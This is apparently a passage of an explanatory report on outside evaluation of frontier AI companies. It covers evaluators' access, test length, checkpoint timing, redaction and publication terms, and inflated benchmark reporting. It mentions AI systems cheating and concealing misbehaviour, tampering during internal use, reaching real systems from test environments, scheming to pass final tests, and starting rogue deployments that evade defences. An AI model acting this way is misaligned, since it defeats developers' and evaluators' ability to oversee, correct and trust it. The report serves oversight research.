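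| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety case documents | Researchers who can provide context |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Goodfire researchers working inside OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying model internals | Access for that work | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

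Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an outside check, though it may make OpenAI's models safer. thezvi compares it to contract work. Transluce's work is closer to an audit. Its planned second stage would include information on how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues that these terms fall far short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Von Arx saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An ordinary OpenAI employee can do both. thezvi adds that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, although checking this is a main reason for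 embedding evaluators.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators would have deep access to the sensitive tools and models most important for checking key safety claims.

OpenAI reasonably argues that an evaluator with one well-defined question may need less access than a company's whole risk team. For example, Apollo could learn a lot about training from the records on its list. But "employee-like access" means more than having the data to answer an agreed question. An employee who notices something odd in a conversation can investigate it, while an assessor with a fixed scope may not have permission to.

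### Whether staff will talk

Interviews help evaluators learn which records to ask for. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was down for a week in March. A log that covers only the weeks when the system was running wouldn't necessarily show that.

Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish information from such a remark, or from any other conversation with employees, unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the example, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm the outage or look for it in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refused and the records weren't available, Apollo couldn't report the outage, but it could say that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions.

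The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and a company can fairly complain if an evaluator publishes a rumour. But OpenAI could also withhold attestation from a true statement, so how well the rule works will depend on how many records Apollo can search without asking OpenAI.

The approval list may be more of an obstacle, because it affects who speaks at all. If an employee who isn't on it approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. That gives employees a reason not to report a problem their manager would rather keep quiet. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would remove this deterrent.

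OpenAI staff already had a reason to be careful, because on 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

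The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni later said that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI, even though Altman had already made his promise.

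Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company that lets evaluators in still needs rules about confidential information, and employees can break them while trying to help. But even if OpenAI is right, employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with an evaluator, and who aren't sure what those colleagues did wrong, will probably say less in interviews. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may share and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

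### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised. An announcement that six evaluators have company laptops is evidence that the developer is willing to let people look, but evidence that the models are safe requires a check likely to reveal a problem if there is one.

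Apollo claims that models haven't tried to work against their developers during internal use. If 20 of 200,000 transcripts of internal use contained such an attempt, evaluators who read 3,000 transcripts chosen at random would have only a 26% chance of seeing at least one. They would need to read about 28,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Whether they read 3,000 or 28,000, evaluators who saw no attempts could truthfully say that they had access to all the transcripts and found nothing.

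Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a similar point about METR's team at Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Six people with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. He works for a security vendor and was commenting from outside, but the Hugging Face investigation supports him, because three people there couldn't read about a week of records without handing most of the work to AI.

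AI agents can search every transcript, but the result depends on how much they miss. In the Hugging Face investigation, an automated search for tampering flagged 96 cases but missed several others that the investigators found, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. Evaluators can estimate the miss rate by reading a random sample themselves, or by planting transcripts with known problems and checking how many the search finds.

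They also need a way to check that the developer has given them everything relevant. The check in the Hugging Face investigation, which traced 100 random messages, is a good model because it compared two sets of records that should have matched. An embedded evaluator could similarly compare a list of alerts with the monitoring system's own count, or a list of training runs with the computing bills. If the developer refuses a comparison, the evaluator can report that. METR has said its report on Anthropic will describe the limits on its scope and access, and Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess.

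## How much time evaluators get, and at what stage

Evaluators with deeper access need more time, because fine-tuning a model, reading its raw reasoning and questioning its engineers each take time. Yet a pre-release test often lasts no more than six days, the time that three people had for the Hugging Face records. How useful a test is also depends on when in the model's development it takes place.

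### Where the days go

Evaluators start by connecting their own software to the developer's API and checking that the model can use the tools each task requires. Then they do a trial run to find faulty tasks, such as one that refers to a missing file or one whose grading program rejects a correct answer. Any model would fail such a task, so an unfixed fault can make a dangerous model look harmless.

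After elicitation, evaluators do the main runs, with several for each task because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. They then read the transcripts, investigate anything surprising, write their report and send it to the developer.

Checking results can continue long after publication. Anthropic corrected its published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, after a better detection system found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. The single-agent test had three such answers, which Anthropic marked wrong, lowering the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The multi-agent test had 11, and Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and ran those problems again. The model still solved eight of them, so that score also fell by only 0.24 points. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points. Running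 problems again gives a more accurate score, but the evaluator needs access to the model for longer.

Some faults aren't discovered for months. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which a model had reached real computer systems from a test environment, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The column recommends that evaluators record the exact configuration of every run so that they can later tell a client whether a newly discovered fault affected its results.

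### Five days compared with twenty

An example with invented numbers shows what an evaluator has to give up in a short test. Three evaluators have 40 tasks and want to run each one six times. A typical run takes eight hours, so they need 40 × 6 × 8 = 1,920 hours of model time. The developer's rate limit, a cap on how heavily they can use the model, allows 20 runs at once, so the main runs take 96 hours, or four full days.

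| Work | Five-day test | Twenty-day test |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | 1 day | 1 day |
| Trial run and repair of faulty tasks | None | 3 days |
| Trying prompts and tools | None | 4 days |
| Main runs | 2 days | 4 days |
| Reading transcripts | 1 day | 4 days |
| Repeating broken or surprising runs | None | 2 days |
| Writing | 1 day | 2 days |

In the five-day test, the evaluators have only 960 hours of model time for the main runs. They can run each task three times instead of six, or drop half the tasks. Dropping the longest tasks would save the most time, since a single 40-hour run uses as much model time as 20 two-hour runs, but a new model is most likely to show new abilities on long, hard tasks.

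Evaluators in the shorter test also can't read every transcript. Three runs of each task produce 120 transcripts, which take 40 hours to read at 20 minutes each. Three people have 24 working hours in a day, so 48 transcripts go unread. In the longer test, the 240 transcripts take 80 hours to read, and the team has 96.

Suppose the model can do one of the dangerous tasks in 20% of runs with an ordinary prompt and in 40% with a good one. Three runs with the ordinary prompt have a 49% chance of producing at least one success. Six runs with the good prompt have a 95% chance. The short test would miss this ability about half the time, even with the same evaluators and tasks.

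Hiring more people would get the transcripts read, but some steps have to wait for others, since nobody can repair a faulty task until a trial run has exposed the fault. A higher rate limit would help more. If the developer allowed 40 runs at once, all 1,920 hours would fit into two days. But a higher limit wouldn't shorten an individual run, so a task that takes the model three days would take up most of the week.

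Charnock and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. They write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, mostly with public benchmarks and existing tools. Their comparison assumes the same number of staff however long the test lasts. A bigger team could get more done in a short test, within the limits above.

### How long evaluators have had

Charnock and colleagues report that in 2025 external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest projects so far have examined a company's systems or research. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to test OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR also worked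 at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

| Subject | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research, UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | 4 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | METR, Redwood Research | About 3 weeks |
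| AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research | METR | About 11 weeks |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's models | Apollo Research | 4 months (planned) |

None of the four tests of a model awaiting release lasted more than two weeks. The other three projects were not tied to a product launch. These seven cases are only the ones with published dates, which developers often omit, as OpenAI did in its system card for Astra.

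Dates also don't show how much work an evaluator did. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for a week but questioned it by hand for only about 22 hours. Readers could compare tests more fairly if system cards gave both the length of access and the hours of expert work.

Evaluators may have had more time in the past. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days for tests that had previously taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into that testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it was confident in its methods.

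Automation answers part of the complaint because it speeds up routine runs and grading, which take up much of a test. A company that has run the same tests on several earlier models also has less to set up. Automation helps less with an unexpected result, because someone has to work out what happened and perhaps design a new test. The abilities that GPT-4's testers found late may have been unexpected results like this, but the report didn't give enough detail to tell.

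### How far extra effort raises a score

Giving a model more resources can matter more than replacing it with a newer one. Buntz reports that GPT-5.5 scored 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical command-line work, and that its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 88.8. Sol scored 91.9 in "ultra mode", which divides a job among several subagents. Ultra mode therefore added 3.1 points, compared with 0.8 from the new model alone, and removed more than a quarter of Sol's remaining failures. An evaluator who had time to test only the ordinary mode would have underestimated what users could do with the model.

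METR found smaller gains when it gave AI agents a harder problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models started from a program that people had already improved many times, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise.

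METR roughly estimates that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% gain. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed. The AI agents achieved more gain per dollar than people only on small budgets, up to $3,300 for the best of them. So a bigger budget doesn't raise every score by much.

Evaluators also need time to tell a small gain from noise. Suppose training times vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1%. An evaluator would need about eight runs each of the old and new programs for a 1% improvement to be twice its standard error. With one run of each, an improvement of that size could easily be due to chance.

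Evaluators usually can't tell in advance whether more effort will raise a score, but they can publish the score at several levels of effort. If the score stopped rising halfway through, the final figure is probably close to the most those methods can achieve. If it was still rising on the last day, readers should treat the final figure as a minimum.

### METR's ten days with Claude Opus 5.5

METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it on 22 September, under an unpaid agreement that covered AI research and development. METR had API access for ten business days, longer than for any other pre-release test in the table, but still called its evaluation preliminary.

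METR tried to assess whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It gave Opus 5.5 five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with extra constraints. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning and comes from a collection of arguments that people have rated.

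Tasks like these are better evidence about the first claim than the second. A model that does badly on hard research tasks is unlikely to transform a company's research, but one that does well might still make little difference if something else, such as computing power, limits the company's progress. The second claim is about how fast Anthropic's research had been moving, which evaluators can learn only from the company's records.

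METR said it was not trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies, or to assess the model's alignment. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination", but findings can be consistent with a conclusion without being strong evidence for it. The same system card still estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

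The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), was briefer. It says that external evaluators, including METR and a company called Frontier Design, tested the model before release. The next sentence reports the model's excellent results on Anthropic's own behavioural audit, so someone reading quickly could assume that METR had also checked the model's behaviour.

During this test, other METR staff were studying the same subject in much more depth. Their 11-week investigation used internal data about training and computing, results from unreleased models and interviews with employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though they considered that figure very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra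 of METR, quoted by thezvi, said after reading the report that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The longer investigation doesn't prove that the September test was wrong. It covered newer models and a later date, and the investigators had far better access, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from time alone. But time clearly mattered when METR looked for bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down over the next 12 months, such as shortages of data or computing power. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but Infobae reports that METR's understanding of them changed several times during the evaluation. If the investigators had had to stop after ten days, they would have had to publish the view they held at that point.

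METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that even after eleven weeks, much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

### Early and final checkpoints

When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it had already trained newer models. It completed one in July and another, which METR calls Model 3, in August or September, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is a variant of Model 3, according to thezvi. Anthropic therefore had some version of that model at least a month before the public did. A test just before release can't prevent harm from a company's earlier internal use of a model.

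Testing the final checkpoint leaves little time to act on the results. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle in which developers test a model, fix the problems and test it again before deciding on release. If each test takes ten business days and the fixes take five, the cycle takes five weeks. An evaluator who receives the final checkpoint two weeks before launch would finish the first test on launch day. The developer could still postpone the launch, but by then the date may be public and customers may be waiting.

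Testing an early checkpoint leaves more time to fix problems, but the results may not apply to the released model. The difference can be small. For example, thezvi considers the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested reasonably close to the released one. A long test can cause the same problem, since Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may change a model significantly during 20 business days. In 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that the checkpoints it tested were basically identical to the models it launched. Outsiders can't check this unless somebody tests both versions.

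A sensible compromise is to divide the work between an early checkpoint and the final one. In the 20-day example, the evaluators spend eight days setting up, repairing tasks and trying prompts, and they could do nearly all of that with the early checkpoint. The developer would then need to hold the final checkpoint for 12 business days instead of 20. The evaluators would have to confirm that their best prompts still worked on it, since later training can change how a model responds to them. They could also repeat some of the early runs on the final checkpoint to measure how much the model had changed.

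Reviews of a developer's safety arguments can fall behind in the same way. METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May. The review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November.

### Testing earlier and more often

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. A company's staff can misuse an unreleased model, outsiders can steal it, and the model can do damage while working as an agent inside the company, as in the Hugging Face attack.

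METR has since tried periodic assessments of whole companies, with one round in February and March 2026 and another from August to October. It recommends asking how much AI is accelerating a developer's research, whether the developer's internal agents could cause serious harm undetected, and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misbehaviour. The answers can change even when the company releases nothing.

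Apollo Research wants evaluators to assess training runs as well as finished models. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. A model that schemes well would behave properly in a final test, but the training records might show that the developer had been rewarding deception. Because developers don't like to publish those records, Apollo Research proposes that an independent organisation read them and report only its conclusion.

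Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. But it argues that recognising scheming takes different skills from building models, and that a specialist could develop those skills by working with several companies. It adds that this will work only if such assessments become normal practice. An evaluator that sees a single run at one cooperative company has no other runs to compare it with.

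UK AISI suggests testing in response to certain events. One is a model beating the previous best scores on general benchmarks, whether it is still in training or already in use. Another is a major change to a released product, such as adding web search or letting customers fine-tune the model. Advances elsewhere could also justify testing again, because a new tool from another company may let people do things with an old model that they couldn't do before. A test in the week before release would come too late to respond to a new best score, and too early to cover product changes or outside advances.

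### What longer tests cost developers

Charnock and colleagues note that a developer's employees must supervise an outside test for as long as it lasts, and that a long test can interfere with the release schedule. The delay could be substantial at the current pace of releases. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, counts 42 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and 60 between Opus 5 and 5.5. Twenty business days, or about four weeks, is two thirds of the shorter gap and nearly half of the longer one.

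The release would be delayed by the full four weeks only if everything else were finished when the test began. Outside evaluators can work while developers run their own tests and build safeguards. Model 3 finished training at least a month before the release of Mythos 5.2, so there may have been time for a twenty-day test without any delay. There would have been less time if Anthropic kept adjusting the model for most of that month, because the final checkpoint would have arrived later.

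Developers could also reserve long tests for the models that most need them, so that minor updates wouldn't require a month of testing. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessments particularly valuable when a model is near or has reached a capability threshold, or when a developer is using a new kind of safeguard. But if only the developer's own tests can show that a model is near a threshold, outsiders depend on the developer to tell them. UK AISI's trigger based on general benchmarks would partly solve this problem, because those benchmarks are quick to run and their scores are hard to keep secret after release. Before release, the developer would still have to share the scores.

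Delaying a release can also reduce safety. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than its recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. If that is true, a month's delay would have kept customers on a more dangerous model for that month. This is a fair reason not to hold back every update for the longest possible test, but it assumes that the new model is safer, and the developer's own tests may not be enough to establish that.

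## What evaluators are allowed to publish

An evaluator with plenty of time and access may find something serious and still need the developer's permission to tell the public. The contract terms for publication range from complete silence to complete freedom:

| Term | What the developer controls | What a favourable report tells readers |
|---|---|---|
| No publication | Everything, since only the developer can describe the results | What the developer chose to say about the test |
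| Approval of the whole text | Whether the report appears and, in practice, much of its wording | That the evaluator was willing to sign a text the developer accepted |
| Redaction that the evaluator may not mention | Which facts readers see | Little about any danger whose evidence the developer could have removed |
| Redaction that the evaluator may disclose and dispute | Which facts readers see, but not whether they know about the gaps | What the evaluator concluded, and which parts readers have to take on trust |
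| Free publication | Nothing after the test | What the evaluator found and chose to report |

Hidden redaction can make a clean report less informative than an outright veto does. In the earlier example, testing missed half of all dangers, and a clean report lowered the chance of danger from 10% to 5.5%. If the developer commissions one test and blocks any unfavourable report, the same clean reports appear as would without a veto, so the figure is still 5.5%. If the developer can instead delete the unfavourable finding and publish the rest, a dangerous model can get a clean report even when the test found the danger. If the developer deleted every such finding, every model would get a clean report, and the chance of danger would stay at 10%.

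A developer with the right to approve the text can usually redact it too, by withholding approval until the evaluator drops a passage.

### Tests that evaluators can't discuss

METR worked under the strictest terms in its 2023 pilots with GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Parts of some newer agreements are equally strict. For example, thezvi notes that Transluce won't be able to publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce publishes good results for the released models, those results may not apply to the internal ones.

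Evaluators may also have to hide that they are testing a model. Under the confidentiality policy that METR described in February 2026, only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer it came from. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". METR warns staff against confirming that they don't have access to something, because a refusal to answer on another occasion could then suggest that they do. It also tells staff not to base comments about AI developers on non-public information.

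These are sensible precautions against leaks, and developers might not share their models without them. But when METR says nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether METR tested it.

### OpenAI's right to approve METR's reports

METR needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol and for an earlier one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from late 2025. In the Sol report, METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential information and not try to change METR's conclusions about safety. METR says it didn't change any conclusions, or the tone, because of the review. It was also free to publish anything that depended only on information that was now public. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

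OpenAI's right to block publication covered more than trade secrets. METR's judgement that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research relied partly on test scores OpenAI had supplied. If those scores weren't public, OpenAI could have blocked METR's main conclusion about risk without finding any error in it.

OpenAI approved the text in which METR gave its explanation, so readers can't be sure that METR could have published a less reassuring explanation if the review had gone badly. There is little reason to doubt METR's account, though, and OpenAI did approve a report that described Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour.

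The redactions in METR's earlier report on GPT-5 seem to have been minor. Lucas Sato of METR listed them in an online comment: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions.

A small amount of missing information can leave readers unable to judge an argument. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR forecast that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would probably stay below 20 hours for the next six months, which it considered too short for the kinds of catastrophe it was assessing. METR listed the assurances from OpenAI that supported each of its assumptions, such as a statement that the model's relevant abilities had not been artificially suppressed. For the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit, METR wrote only that OpenAI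 had shared confidential information. Readers couldn't see what that information was, and METR hadn't independently verified any of the assurances.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated more freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one but couldn't have made it highly robust against the companies' defences.

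None of the companies had a right to approve the public report. METR notified them by sending a draft a week before the planned publication date, then made minor edits to correct or add information.

The companies could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without disclosure.

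Each company could also leave the project without METR telling anyone, as long as it hadn't yet approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report before asking for that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's assessment and then left. Suppose five companies take part, METR finds a serious problem at one, and that company leaves. The public report would cover four companies with no serious problem and not mention the fifth. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers couldn't tell if it had.

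METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it seldom pushed back on redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful editor would cut such claims anyway, so the omissions matter mainly if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard, and readers can't check whether it did.

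METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell which one has the most to fix. Its conclusion about internal agents in general might apply much more to one company than to another.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment

METR's 11-week investigation of AI-driven research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, shows how much a developer can remove from a report even when the evaluator may disclose the redactions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. According to thezvi, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic's research and a detailed description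 of the data METR had seen.

Readers can still examine some of the evidence, including METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But they can't examine the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters more for predicting whether the acceleration will continue, or fully assess the disagreements within METR's team. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the project's staff thought the pace had probably about doubled. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

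Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about.

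This argument is stronger here than for most safety findings, because some of the best evidence that research is accelerating also shows how to accelerate it. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and outsiders can't tell which redactions were for safety and which were to protect its business.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

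The public statement was literally consistent with that figure, but many readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was well short of a doubling. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

An evaluator that reads both the private and published versions of a report can tell the public when the published one is misleading, even if it can't reveal everything in the private one. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, it found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. For its work on the February 2026 report, METR also had a version that included five passages missing from the public one.

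### The October negotiations

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October, Reuters reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

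The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees observe the evaluators at work, and preventing an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

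Evaluators' freedom to publish depends on what their contracts count as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Almost everything an evaluator learns about an unreleased model is non-public. If a contract treats all of it as confidential, a developer with the right to redact has nearly as much power as one with the right to approve the whole report.

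On 15 October, Anthropic announced less restrictive terms for METR. Reuters reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted information. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier have similar publication rights, but those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish.

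Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI also gives it some protection. According to thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Anthropic's practice of giving new evaluators fewer publication rights makes sense if it mainly worries that inexperienced partners will leak secrets. But new evaluators also have the most to lose from a critical report, since the developer might not invite them back. A favourable report from an evaluator that needs approval to publish therefore deserves more caution than a similar one from METR.

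METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It asked developers to allow timely publication of assessments and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

### What selective publication did to antidepressant research

To measure how much selective publication distorts the public record, researchers need to know the unpublished results. Outsiders have no complete list of AI safety tests, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has detailed files on the trials that drug companies submit when they seek approval. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total, with what medical journals published.

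| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 74 trials, 51 appeared in journals, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 (51%) positive. It had judged 11 of the 48 trials that appeared positive in journals (23%) to be negative or questionable.

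Turner and colleagues also measured how much better patients did on the drugs than on a placebo. The average difference was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data but 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the FDA's figure to 0.37. The remaining increase came from how the published papers reported their results.

All 12 drugs still did better than a placebo when the researchers combined the FDA's data for each drug, so selective publication exaggerated a real benefit. The researchers couldn't tell whether the drug companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them.

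An AI developer with approval rights can stop a report from appearing, as with the 22 unpublished antidepressant trials, or press for changes that make a bad result look better, as with the 11 misleading papers. The way papers reported their results accounted for about 40% of the exaggeration in the antidepressant research, so a rule that only required every evaluator to publish something would leave much of the problem in place.

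The amount of distortion could be quite different in AI. External evaluators usually write their own reports and have reputations to protect, whereas drug companies often write up their own trials. But nobody can repeat Turner and colleagues' calculation for AI without something like the FDA's files.

### Reporting the best of several scores

Developers can also mislead people with genuine results if they run a test several times and report only the best score. Suppose a model's true score is 50, but luck makes it score 45 half the time and 55 the other half. If the developer runs the test twice and reports the higher score, it will report 55 three times out of four. The reported score will average 52.5, although the model hasn't improved.

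More attempts increase the exaggeration. If N scores are independent and have normally distributed errors, the average highest score is:

true score + c × standard error

Here c depends only on N. A test with 100 independent questions has a standard error of about 5 points for a model that gets half of them right, which gives these figures for a true score of 50:

| Number of scores (N) | c | Average highest score | Average lowest score |
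|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8 | 47.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7 | 42.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 60.0 | 40.0 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A few companies could test many variants and choose which scores to make public. To show how much luck could affect a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which received scores 17 points apart. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

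Meta's variants were different models, so choosing the highest scorer was partly a sensible way to find the best one. A developer can remove the exaggeration that comes from picking the highest score by testing the chosen model again and publishing only the new score. The new score is just as noisy, but the developer didn't pick it for being high.

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. It also calculated a time horizon of about 10 hours for a hypothetical agent that did as well on each task as whichever tested agent did best on that task. METR warned that this second figure was biased upward because it used the luckiest agent on each task. Cheating or real differences in skill may also explain some of the gap.

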